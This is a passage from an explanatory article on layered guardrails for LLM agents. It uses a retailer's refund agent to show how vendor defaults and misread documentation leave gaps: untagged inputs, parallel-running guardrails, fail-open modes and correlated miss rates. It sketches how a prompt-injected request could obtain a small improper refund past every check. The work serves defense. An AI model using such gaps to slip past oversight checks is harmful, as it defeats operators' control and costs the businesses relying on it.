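# How developers misread what layered AI guardrails guarantee

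## What a guardrail is and what a guarantee consists of

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies build these models into applications that answer customers, write software or keep accounts. Many of these applications also let the model act through tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding program to run a function, a command or an outside service. An application that works through tool calls is called an agent. Nobody can predict everything a model will produce, so developers surround it with guardrails, which are checks and limits meant to stop unwanted inputs, outputs or actions.

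The meaning of "guardrail" varies. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defenses against users who try to bypass a model's safety rules, describes a guardrail mainly as a screen on the text going into and out of a model. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) includes any mechanism that allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action while the system is running. The widest usage, which Pozo Ramos follows on the tutorial site Real Python, also includes permission rules, approval prompts and sandboxes.

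Most applications have several guardrails. Each one is called a layer, and the whole set is called the stack. Developers stack guardrails for defense in depth, the practice of using several protections so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm.

Suppose an online retailer has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes how a similar agent without controls might refund more than its authorized limit or look up one customer's data while serving another. The retailer has given its agent four layers of guardrails. An input filter reads each customer's message. An LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether something is acceptable, reads every refund the agent proposes. A limit in code blocks any refund of $500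 or more. An employee has to approve refunds above $50.

### The kinds of guardrail, in the order a request meets them

The first layer a request meets is usually a system prompt rather than a check. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation, and developers put rules in it, such as a ban on refunding final-sale items. The model reads these rules along with everything else. They make some behavior less likely but cannot block it by themselves. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested agents on three benchmarks with the rules only in the prompt. In 20% to 78% of tasks, the agents broke rules that code could have enforced. Better models help. On one benchmark, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5, both now old, cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. But current models enforce no security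 boundary between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Text in an email or a web page can therefore make a model follow instructions its developer did not intend, which is called prompt injection.

An input filter reads the user's message before the main model does and can block it. The filter may be a list of patterns, a small trained classifier or another language model. Lists of known bad phrases are the weakest type because, as David C notes, people can reword an attack in endless ways. The filter's position also matters. In the agent toolkit described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain.

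An LLM judge can run at any point in the system and reads whatever the developer passes to it, such as a message, a draft answer or a proposed action. Because it can process meaning, it might detect that a customer's story about a lost parcel contradicts the delivery record. But its verdict also depends on wording. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a family of small models that screen text. Its verdict on a command that deletes everything on a machine depends on the surrounding text, even though the important fact is that nobody can undo the command. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) therefore treats the judge as an adviser that can flag what the mechanical checks have passed but cannot overturn their rejections.

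A model cannot pay out money itself. It emits a request, and ordinary software decides whether to execute it, so that software is the natural place for a hard limit. A tool-call check reads the tool's name and the arguments the model has filled in, and it can refuse to run the call. The $500 limit is a check of this kind. Many such checks consider each call separately. AWS says its standard policies consider only the current request. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an imaginary private-banking agent whose trades can each look harmless while their total becomes ruinous. It adds a second type of rule that keeps a running total and stops trading at $60,000 per session.

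A permission rule checks who is requesting which tool, and it can block a tool entirely. AWS's gateway, which an agent's tool calls pass through, refuses every call unless a rule permits it. It also omits tools that the rules would always refuse from the list it gives the model. Some of the facts these rules use are more reliable than others. In AWS's example of a bulk discount, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. A rule can keep that quantity within bounds, but this does not establish that the quantity is correct.

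A sandbox confines the process in which the agent runs. It can block operations, such as opening a file or a network connection, that reach outside the permitted area. This is useful for a coding agent that might overwrite someone's files. It would do little for the retailer, because the refund agent needs access to the payment service.

A human approval step pauses the run. In OpenAI's toolkit, the program records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves its state, and resumes when a person or a policy approves or rejects the action. The reviewer reads what the screen shows. Developers choose how much one approval permits. AWS's banking example ties each approval to a single large trade so that the agent cannot use one approval for later trades.

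The output filter comes last and checks the response before the user sees it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that can block a forbidden response even after an attack has influenced the agent. Such a filter could keep another customer's address out of a reply, but it can't stop the refund, which the payment service has already sent by then.

### Deterministic and statistical checks

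The refund limit is a deterministic check, a rule in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. LLM judges and trained classifiers are statistical, meaning they are right in some share of cases, which someone has to measure. Hong and colleagues went through the rulebooks of their three benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Nearly all of these needed only a simple check, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's name. The share was lowest, at 34 of 57, in a rulebook drafted by a language model. The remaining rules concerned tone, fabricated information, some fixed procedures and common sense. One of them forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, which requires a judgment about what counts as asking. Code could enforce a different and weaker rule by blocking the compensation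 tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation".

Part of the reason is mathematical. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs, and calls a guard exact if it blocks everything in B and passes everything else. If the model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether a given string is in B. If B is decidable, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether a string is in B by searching through prompts and random seeds until the model produces the string, then running the guard on it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, so it can have an exact guard. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever perform a harmful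 action, so no guard can sort all programs correctly by inspecting their text in advance.

The result is different for a monitor that watches actions. If it observes every action and can stop each one, it enforces a ban on a listed set of actions exactly, by halting the program when its next action is on the list. The refund limit works this way. For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary. Their theorem does not give an error rate for real guards, and an exact guard exists in principle if outputs have a maximum length.

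A deterministic rule can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a layer of 174 pattern rules let through 13.4% of the agent actions it should have blocked.

### The six parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is what a control ensures, on which traffic, under which conditions and how reliably. A full statement of one has six parts.

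1. The property ensured: the event that the control prevents or makes rarer. "No single call to the refund tool for $500 or more goes through" is specific enough to check. Many statements are not. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no requirement at all and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".
2. The coverage: the part of the application's traffic that the guardrail actually examines. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, start from the fact that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. An action that crosses this point counts as checked, whether or not the control then decides correctly.
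3. The conditions: whatever has to hold for the control to work. AWS's running totals depend on a session identifier that accompanies each request. If the application leaves it out, the gateway generates a new one, and the history starts empty.
4. The strength: always, or at a measured rate. The miss rate is the share of cases that should be stopped which a guardrail lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it blocks. Wang and colleagues separate the rate at which attacks pass a guardrail from the rate at which they succeed against the whole system, since the model may still refuse an attack that the guardrail missed.
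5. The response when triggered: block, pause, rewrite, hand over to a person, or merely record. The judges in Yang's study could answer "review". Counting that answer as a catch or as a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions, and the right count depends on whether a person is there to do the reviewing.
6. The behavior when the guardrail itself breaks. It can fail open and let traffic through, or fail closed and stop it. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tested one set of scanners in a configuration where errors fail open. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed if the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable.

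Koch proposes a similar form with seven fields: who acts, the kind of action, the resource affected, the precondition, the decision, the evidence the control must leave behind, and the person accountable for it. The last two are useful additions, but the form has no field for strength or breakdown.

### Three misreadings

When nobody has written down the six parts of a guarantee, people infer them from a product's name, its presence in the configuration, or the number of boxes in a diagram.

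The first misreading is to assume that a guardrail covers everything its name suggests. "Input filter" sounds like a filter on all input. The retailer's filter reads only what customers type, but the agent also reads order notes and uploaded receipts, which reach the model through tools. The refund limit has a similar gap if the agent can grant store credit through a second tool that has no limit. Toyoda and colleagues measured such gaps by running a fixed set of 15 actions under real controls and comparing the controls' records with those of a sensor in the operating system's kernel. With permission checks inside the agent software and a gateway in front of its tool servers, the controls checked all seven tool calls. In every run, the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect without any check. The full set of actions used only four of the 15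 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, so the findings about the other 11 rest on analysis rather than testing.

The second mistake is to assume that an installed control is active. Each rule in AWS's policy engine is either active or log-only. According to AWS, the engine evaluates both kinds on every request but enforces only the active ones; a log-only rule records a problem without blocking it. Suppose the retailer's engineers tested the refund limit in log-only mode and forgot to activate it. The rule would check every refund and log denials on a dashboard, but refunds over the limit would still be paid. Sandboxes can have a similar problem. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that most agent software comes with some kind of sandbox, but that developers often have to turn it on. Toyoda and colleagues guarded against this mistake in their own measurements. Before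 each run, they sent one action that the policy had to deny, and they started only after the control had refused it and a record of the refusal had appeared.

The third misreading is to treat the number of layers as a measure of the stack's strength. Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay $45 to a customer who is owed nothing. The sum is under both thresholds, so neither the limit in code nor the employee stops it. If the misleading text was in an uploaded receipt, the input filter never examined it, and only one of the four layers, the judge, can stop the payment. Twelve such refunds, each passing in the same way, come to $540, more than the code would allow in a single payment. Even when several layers do examine the same case, their miss rates can be multiplied only if the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the probability of a miss by another. Yang found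 that a rule layer and a judge were roughly independent, but two judges were not. Extra layers may not widen the coverage either. In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every combination of controls above the operating-system kernel.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Product documentation shows what a maker says its control does. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that the service intercepts all agent traffic through its gateways. A reader can learn from this that the control covers only traffic through a gateway, but not whether a particular retailer has routed its refund tool through one. Reliability theory shows what follows from assumptions such as independence, but not whether those assumptions hold in a given system.

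Controlled tests can measure a miss rate, but only for the cases tested. Yang states that the study's results describe its collections of actions and not the worst case, since no attacker adapted to the guardrails during the measurement. Field studies of real deployments can show how common a misconfiguration is, meaning a protection that is present but set up so that it does not work as intended. A misconfiguration does not by itself show that anyone was harmed.

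Interviews and surveys show what people believe and what they report doing, and the two may differ widely. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor organizations for cyberattacks, nearly all participants named retrieval, which supplies a model with reference documents, as a safeguard against fabricated answers and over-reliance, but only one reported using it. Tests would be needed to find out whether it would have helped the others. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen and often trace how it did, but they cannot show how often guardrails fail, because nobody files a report when a guardrail correctly stops a refund.

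## What guardrail documentation promises and leaves out

Guardrail documentation tends to open with a promise and describe the limits later. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* introduces the filters on Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, as a way to "help detect and filter undesirable content" in users' prompts and models' responses. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* is worded more confidently. In one of its examples, Model Armor, Google's screening service, blocks a prompt meant to persuade a model to reveal secret keys, but the example doesn't mention that the service might miss such a prompt.

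The makers disclose many limits, though sometimes on a different page from the promise. A developer who relies on a product's name or keeps its default settings can end up with much less protection than expected. This is true of Bedrock, Model Armor, OpenAI's Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), OpenAI Guardrails (a separate library that wraps calls to a model in checks), NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and the content filter in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most of the documentation is undated, and makers revise it. The settings below are from the makers' documentation in late 2026, except for a few older ones given with their date or version.

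### What the check looks for

Suppose the retailer wants its output filter to keep other customers' addresses out of replies. Model Armor's Sensitive Data Protection filter doesn't look for addresses in its basic configuration, although most people would call a home address sensitive. According to Google Cloud, that configuration looks for credit card numbers, financial account numbers, US social security numbers, US taxpayer numbers, Google Cloud credentials and Google Cloud API keys. To catch addresses, the developer has to use the advanced configuration and specify what to look for.

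Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks come with the strongest promise, because they use proof to check a model's answer against written rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the developer uploads a document, such as a returns policy, and the service extracts logical rules and variables from it for the developer to review and test. When the application runs, language models translate each conversation into those variables, and formal logic determines whether the answer follows from the rules. If it does, the result is "valid", which AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains as mathematically proven correct, given the premises and the policy rules.

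The premises can come from the customer. Suppose the policy grants a refund for any lost parcel, a customer writes that a parcel is lost, and the agent replies that a refund is due. The reply is valid even if the parcel was delivered. AWS gives a similar example, in which a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The check might accept the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

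The proof also depends on the translation, which language models produce, so the logic is exact but its input may be wrong. AWS uses several models for the translation and reports an ambiguity when they disagree. This should catch some errors, but not those that all the models share.

The service does not verify statements that it cannot translate into the policy's variables. AWS tells developers to read the list of untranslated claims that accompanies most results, but its own sample code for combining several findings into one verdict skips this step. The code picks the most severe finding and ranks "no translations" as less severe than "valid", so a request that produces one finding of each type comes out as valid overall. AWS also says that the checks offer no protection against prompt injection, can't tell whether an answer is off topic, and work only in US English. It recommends running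 them together with Bedrock's other filters.

### Which traffic it covers

In the Agents SDK, whether an agent's guardrails run depends on its place in the chain. Suppose the retailer splits its agent into a reception agent and a refund agent. The reception agent greets customers and passes refund requests to the refund agent, which the SDK calls a handoff. The engineers attach an input guardrail to the refund agent because it handles the money. But input guardrails run only for the first agent, so this one never runs when a customer arrives through reception. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output, so one on the reception agent does nothing when the refund agent writes the reply.

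Tool guardrails fit better here because they run every time the agent calls the tool they belong to. But they cover only function tools, which developers define themselves. They don't cover the tools that OpenAI hosts or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files, and those built-in tools can do a lot of damage. A later Japanese edition of the same page, OpenAI's *ガードレール*, adds that tool guardrails don't apply to the handoff itself, and that agents used as tools by other agents don't yet have a direct option for them.

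OpenAI advises developers who need a check around every custom tool call to put the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The retailer's refund tool is a function tool, so a guardrail on it would cover every refund made through it, whichever agent makes the call.

On Bedrock, coverage can depend on tags, markers that the developer puts around parts of a prompt. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that on InvokeModel, one of the calls an application can use to get an answer from a model, the prompt-attack filter does nothing unless the developer has tagged the user's input. (AWS counts both prompt injection and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules as prompt attacks.) Tags are necessary because a developer's own instructions can look very much like an attack. "You are a banking assistant" and "You are a chemistry expert" have the same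 form, and the filter needs the tags to identify which one came from the user.

Tags also have an effect that is easier to overlook. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that without tags, every filter except the prompt-attack filter processes the whole prompt, but once there are tags, no filter processes the text outside them. So if the retailer's engineers tag the customer's message but not the text of an uploaded receipt, they turn on the prompt-attack filter for the message and turn off every filter for the receipt, including the filters for hate speech, banned words and personal data that processed it before. AWS presents this as a way to leave out material that the developer deems safe, such as search results from trusted documentation. A stranger's receipt does not belong in that category, but it also goes unfiltered if it is left untagged.

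Automated Reasoning checks also need tags on InvokeModel calls and an equivalent marking on Converse, another call for reaching a model. If either is missing, the request succeeds but the check doesn't run. AWS warns that "a misconfigured request can silently go unvalidated". The only sign is a counter in the response, which reads 0 when it should be at least 1. An untagged InvokeModel call therefore skips both the prompt-attack filter and the Automated Reasoning checks, while the filters for content, topics, words and sensitive information still run. An engineer who sees those filters working could reasonably conclude that the whole guardrail is on.

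Input length also limits what a guardrail checks. Most Model Armor filters screen up to 65,536 tokens, or roughly 262,000 characters, according to Google Cloud. If a filter finds a violation, it reports a match. If it finds none and the text is over the limit, it returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found". An application that blocks only on a match will let that text through. Model Armor also checks only the first 256 links in a text and skips files larger than 4 MB.

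These token limits change. An older copy of Google Cloud's limits gives 10,000 tokens for the prompt-injection filter, and an older copy of its *Model Armor overview* gives 2,000. Under the 2,000-token limit, longer text made detection less accurate without producing an error. Both the limit and the warning have since improved, so any description of the filter's coverage based on either old limit is now outdated.

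The same product can also cover different things depending on how an application connects to it. Google's overview says Model Armor can screen documents, including detecting malicious text inside PDFs. But Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, which covers the platform where developers use Google's Gemini models, states that this integration doesn't support screening documents or file uploads. If the retailer built its agent on that platform, it would need a separate call to Model Armor to screen uploaded receipts.

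On that platform, adding a guardrail can even disable another. If a request names a Model Armor template, which is a set of filters and thresholds, the platform ignores its own built-in safety filters for that request. If the developer configures both, the request fails with an error. A developer who counted the template and the built-in filters as two layers would have only one in operation. By contrast, when a developer configures the built-in filters and Model Armor's project-wide "floor settings", both run and the stricter outcome applies. A template overrides the floor settings for its own request, although Google Cloud adds that floor settings define minimum requirements for templates.

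### How reliably it works

The makers' pages give much less information about how well the guardrails work. Google Cloud describes the risk of false alarms at each Model Armor setting in words ("very low", "moderate", "high") and gives no miss rate. AWS notes that Bedrock's detection of personal information is probabilistic but gives no figure. Some reticence is reasonable, since a miss rate depends on the traffic and a single number could mislead. But developers then have to look to tests to find out how well the guardrails work.

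Even the names of the settings can mislead. In Bedrock's prompt-attack filter, a developer chooses None, Low, Medium or High, and High filters the most. In Model Armor, the developer chooses the confidence level required to flag something, so High is the most permissive setting and flags only near-certain violations. An engineer who moved the retailer's configuration from Bedrock to Model Armor and kept everything on "High" would go from the strictest level to the loosest.

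A filter's effectiveness can also change while its configuration stays the same. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, and customers get the updates automatically. AWS intends the updates to address new attacks, so they should help overall. But a miss rate the retailer measured in the spring applies only to the models in use then, and AWS recommends continued testing.

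### When the check runs

OpenAI's general guide recommends input guardrails for developers who want to "Block disallowed user requests before the main model runs". But by default, an input guardrail in the Agents SDK starts alongside the model and its tool calls, according to OpenAI's reference page for the TypeScript version. The model may therefore have already run tools by the time the guardrail triggers.

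With the refund agent, the sequence could go like this:

1. A customer sends a message designed to obtain a refund that nobody owes. The SDK starts the input guardrail and the refund agent at the same moment.
2. The agent's model answers first. It emits a tool call for a $45 refund.
3. The LLM judge finds the story plausible, and the sum is too small to trigger the employee's approval or the limit in code.
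4. The refund tool runs and the payment service sends the money.
5. The input guardrail finishes and correctly recognizes the message as an attack. It triggers what OpenAI calls a tripwire, and the SDK raises an error and halts the run.

The guardrail's decision was correct, so a log of its verdicts would show a success even though the retailer lost $45. The outcome also depends on whether the guardrail finishes before the refund is issued, so the same message might lose the retailer money one time and not the next. A developer who tests it once and sees the guardrail finish first could wrongly conclude that the retailer is protected. An $80 refund would be safer, because the run pauses until an employee approves it, and the guardrail has probably finished by then.

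One setting fixes this by making the SDK wait for the guardrail before it calls the model. OpenAI's guide and reference page both show an input guardrail with parallel running switched off. Developers who copy the example get a blocking guardrail, but those who write their own and omit that line get a parallel one. According to RVV-karma, an outside contributor who wrote documentation for the setting, the Python SDK added it in version 0.5.x. RVV-karma listed preventing race conditions among the reasons to use blocking mode.

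OpenAI Guardrails, a separate library, has a similar arrangement under different names. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes up to three stages. "Preflight" checks run before the model call, "input" checks run in parallel with the call, and "output" checks run on the text the model generates. OpenAI's example of an input check detects attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. A developer who puts that check in the "input" stage can't rely on it to finish before the model starts.

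With Bedrock, by contrast, if a filter flags the input, the application receives a preset message and Bedrock discards the model's answer, according to AWS. A refund request in that answer would therefore never reach the retailer's software.

Output checks can run too late when an application streams its replies, showing the text piece by piece as the model writes it. NeMo Guardrails calls its checks rails. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* explains that when a developer turns on streaming for output rails, the default is to send each piece of text to the user first and check it afterwards. If a piece triggers a rail, the stream ends with an error, but the user has already received everything up to that point. NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.21.0 has the same default and warns that users may receive text before it is blocked. For the retailer, the piece that triggers the rail could contain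 another customer's address. A second setting reverses the order, so the rails check each piece before the user sees it.

The other makers' defaults are more cautious. Microsoft says Azure's standard streaming mode holds text back and releases it in chunks after filtering. Customers can switch to an "asynchronous filter", which removes the delay but flags content late, in increments of up to about 1,000 characters. An increment of that size can contain a good deal of harmful text. When Microsoft (2023) introduced the feature, it acknowledged that users might see some harmful content and restricted the mode to approved customers with suitable uses. All customers can now turn it on. OpenAI Guardrails leaves streaming off by default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, from the library's former documentation site, labels the streaming option "Fast but Less Safe".

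### What happens after a detection

A developer who sets up Bedrock's prompt-attack filter has to choose between "Block" and "Detect (no action)". With the second option, the filter reports the attack but lets the prompt through. The label is clear to the person who picks it, but a colleague who later sees only that the application "has prompt-attack detection" can't tell which option is on.

Some Bedrock features have no blocking option. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that an application can call at any point, for example before a tool runs or after it returns a result, so it can check text that doesn't pass through a filter on customer messages. The application sends the text, names the checks it wants, and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each. Despite the word "guardrail" in its name, the service never blocks or alters anything.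 Developers have to build the response themselves, and they can handle the same score differently at different steps. If the retailer used the service to examine uploaded receipts, its engineers would have to pick a threshold and write the code that rejects a receipt scoring above it.

Automated Reasoning checks are also detect-only. The application receives the findings and decides whether to serve the answer, have the model rewrite it, or ask the user for clarification. AWS recommends a loop in which the model rewrites an invalid answer and the service checks it again, with a maximum of two to five rounds. If the answer remains invalid, AWS recommends blocking it and returning a fallback message in its table of recommended actions, but the flow diagram on the same page ends by returning the best available answer with a warning. A developer could follow either in good faith, so the retailer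 might withhold a false statement about refunds or send it with a caveat.

Google Cloud's Model Armor can either inspect and block or only inspect. The command that turns on project-wide screening for the Gemini platform selects inspection only, and a second command is needed to turn on blocking. In inspection mode, the service records violations in Google's logging system if logging is on. A developer who ran only the first command and had no logging would have a filter that examines every request without blocking or recording violations. Google recommends inspection mode as a starting point but states that it is useless without logs.

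OpenAI Guardrails blocks by default. OpenAI's *Tripwires* shows the option that turns blocking off; the application must then check the results and act on them. When a tool call fails a guardrail check, the library by default rejects only that call and lets the agent continue, so that the agent can explain the problem to the user.

### What happens when the guardrail breaks

Guardrails are software and can fail to run. When a guardrail cannot execute, OpenAI Guardrails defaults to "Fail-Safe Mode", in which the library continues and reports that the guardrail found no violation. The alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error. OpenAI's documentation for the TypeScript version gives the same default.

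OpenAI calls its default guardrail setting "Fail-Safe Mode", but it fails open, letting traffic through when a guardrail breaks. The name matches how the term is used for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. In most of engineering, though, a fail-safe device moves to a harmless state when it breaks, as a train's air brakes come on when the pipe loses pressure. By that standard, a fail-safe guardrail should stop traffic. A developer who has that meaning in mind will read "Fail-Safe Mode" as the cautious choice and see no reason to change it.

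OpenAI's example of a guardrail failure is an invalid model name, a typing error that lasts until somebody corrects it, so the usual argument for failing open, that outages are short, doesn't cover this case. Suppose an engineer at the retailer mistypes the name of the model behind the LLM judge. Every call to the judge fails, and each time the library reports that the judge's tripwire did not trigger, the same result it reports when a working judge approves a refund. Code that checks only this value can't distinguish the two cases. The retailer could run for months without the judge evaluating a single refund, and its records would look as if every customer had been honest.

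Google's integration also fails open, but it handles at least some configuration mistakes better. The Gemini platform processes requests without screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. In blocking mode, however, the integration reports errors such as missing permissions or an exhausted quota, and a request that refers to a template missing from its region fails. For Gemini Enterprise, a separate product, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* mentions both a fail-open and a fail-closed mode.

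The table lists the settings that matter most for the refund agent.

| Part of the guarantee | Product | Default or fixed behavior | To change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Bedrock, InvokeModel calls (AWS) | Prompt-attack filter skips untagged input | Tag all untrusted text |
| Timing | Agents SDK, input guardrails (OpenAI) | `runInParallel: true` | Set to `false` |
| Timing | NeMo Guardrails, streamed output (NVIDIA) | `stream_first: True` | Set to `False` |
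| Response | Model Armor, floor settings on the Gemini platform (Google Cloud) | `INSPECT_ONLY` | Set to `INSPECT_AND_BLOCK` |
| Response | Bedrock, InvokeGuardrailChecks (AWS) | Returns scores, never blocks | Write blocking code in the application |
| Breakdown | OpenAI Guardrails, Python (OpenAI) | `raise_guardrail_errors=False` | Set to `True` |

### The makers' case for these defaults

The makers disclose every limit above in their own documentation, several of them in boxes headed "Warning" or "Important". AWS also publishes a list of what its Automated Reasoning checks don't do, and many software products have no such list.

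The defaults also save time. A check that runs before the model starts delays every reply, including the great majority that contain nothing wrong. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a mean wait for the first piece of text of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. A wait of more than three seconds is a serious drawback in a chat application. But the comparison only turns streaming as a whole on and off, so it doesn't show how long users would wait if the text were streamed and each piece checked before it was sent. A cautious developer would want to know, because that option might keep much of the gain.

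OpenAI similarly presents the choice between parallel and blocking guardrails as a trade-off, with parallel guardrails suited to applications where low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work. If an agent only answers questions, the wasted work is tokens that the company pays for and throws away. The argument is weaker for an agent that moves money, because a refund issued before the guardrail finishes can't simply be discarded. The SDK runs guardrails in parallel by default for both kinds of agent, which suits the one that only answers questions.

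Failing open keeps applications available when a filter goes down. If the Gemini platform refused every request while Model Armor was down, a fault in the filter would take down every application that relies on it. For a shop's chat assistant, an hour without screening may well do less harm than an hour without service. The retailer could also let ordinary questions through during an outage and hold back refunds. Detect-only modes are also useful because they let a team see what a filter would have blocked before it starts blocking real customers.

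Most of these defaults are defensible for some application, but a developer can't infer one from another, or from a product's reputation for strictness. OpenAI Guardrails is cautious about streaming and blocks violations unless the developer says otherwise, but it fails open. NeMo Guardrails applies its rails to streamed text only after the user has received it.

### When the documentation itself is wrong

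Documentation can also misdescribe the product. In August 2025, the Agents SDK documentation introduced guardrails as checks on user input that run in parallel with the agent, and didn't mention output. A contributor pointed this out in pull request 1482. Abbas-Asad (2025), in *Docs*, argued that the sentence implied that guardrails apply only to user input and could lead developers to underuse output checks. The maintainers merged a corrected sentence on August 14.

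The old sentence understated what guardrails cover. This was the less dangerous kind of error, because a developer who believed it might have left out a useful layer but would not have relied on one that wasn't there. The new sentence mentions both input and output guardrails, but readers still have to learn elsewhere that each type runs for only one agent in the chain.

The episode is evidence that one careful reader thought the sentence could mislead and that the maintainers found the correction worth making, but not that anyone had been misled. Likewise, none of the defaults in the table is evidence that developers misunderstood it. The documentation establishes that "Fail-Safe Mode" lets traffic through, and a developer might understandably assume that it blocks traffic. Only studies of developers can show how many make that assumption, how many read the warning in time, and how many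 never open the page.

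## Why adding layers does not simply multiply protection

Guardrail makers rarely publish miss rates, so a developer can't easily identify a guardrail that catches nearly everything and will probably install several instead. There is a strong case for doing so. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one protection that fails one time in a hundred with ten that each fail one time in ten. If harm occurs only when all ten fail at once, and their failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The ten weaker protections together are then a hundred million times safer than the single better one.

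Much of modern engineering relies on the same multiplication. Aviation regulators want a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, a rate too low for a laboratory to verify. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains how engineers use redundancy to solve this problem. If one part fails with probability 1 in 10,000 over some period, two independent parts both fail with probability 1 in 100 million, and engineers can establish that figure by calculation.

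Dung and Mai then change one assumption. If the ten failures are perfectly correlated, so that each protection fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together one time in ten. Nine of them add nothing, although each is as reliable as before. Dung and Mai are writing about methods for making AI models themselves safe, and they conclude only tentatively, by argument and not by measurement, that many of these methods share weaknesses. But their arithmetic applies equally to guardrails, provided every layer examines the case in question. (For the retailer's $45 refund, only the judge was in a position to stop it, so there was nothing to multiply.)

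### The joint miss rate of two layers

Real stacks lie somewhere between one in ten billion and one in ten. For two layers, an exact formula gives the joint miss rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the two layers, and p₁p₂ is what the joint miss rate would be if the layers were independent. The correlation between their misses is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the layers are independent, positive if they miss the same cases more often than chance would produce, and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. If we record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, the record for a layer with miss rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the square root is the product of the two layers' standard deviations. Multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds p₁p₂.

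Suppose the retailer's input filter and LLM judge both examine every improper refund request, each misses 10% of them, and ρ is 0.4. The first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The second is 0.4 times the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036. The joint miss rate is their sum, 0.046 or 4.6%, compared with 1% if the two layers' misses were independent. The table shows other values of ρ for the same two layers.

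| ρ | Joint miss rate | Improper requests, out of 1,000, that only the second layer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54 |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of improper refunds that get through. ρ can also be negative, and with these miss rates it can go as low as about −0.11. At that value, each layer catches everything the other misses, so the joint miss rate is zero.

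With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs of layers' misses are no longer enough to determine the joint miss rate, which is how often all the layers miss the same case.

### False alarms add up

An acceptable request must pass every layer. If four independent layers each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, together they block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of acceptable requests. They block fewer in total when their false alarms are correlated, because more of those false alarms fall on the same requests.

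Because most customers are honest, adding a second layer is a worse trade than it looks from the percentages alone. Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 refund requests, of which 100 are improper, and uses the two layers with ρ = 0.4. The first layer lets 10 improper requests through, and the second cuts that to between 4 and 5. If each layer also has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the false alarms are independent, the second layer blocks about 470 more honest customers to stop 5 or 6 more improper refunds.

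The retailer could instead block a request only when both layers flag it. The false-alarm rate would drop to 0.25%, but the pair would miss 15.4% of improper requests, more than either layer would miss alone.

### Why layers fail together

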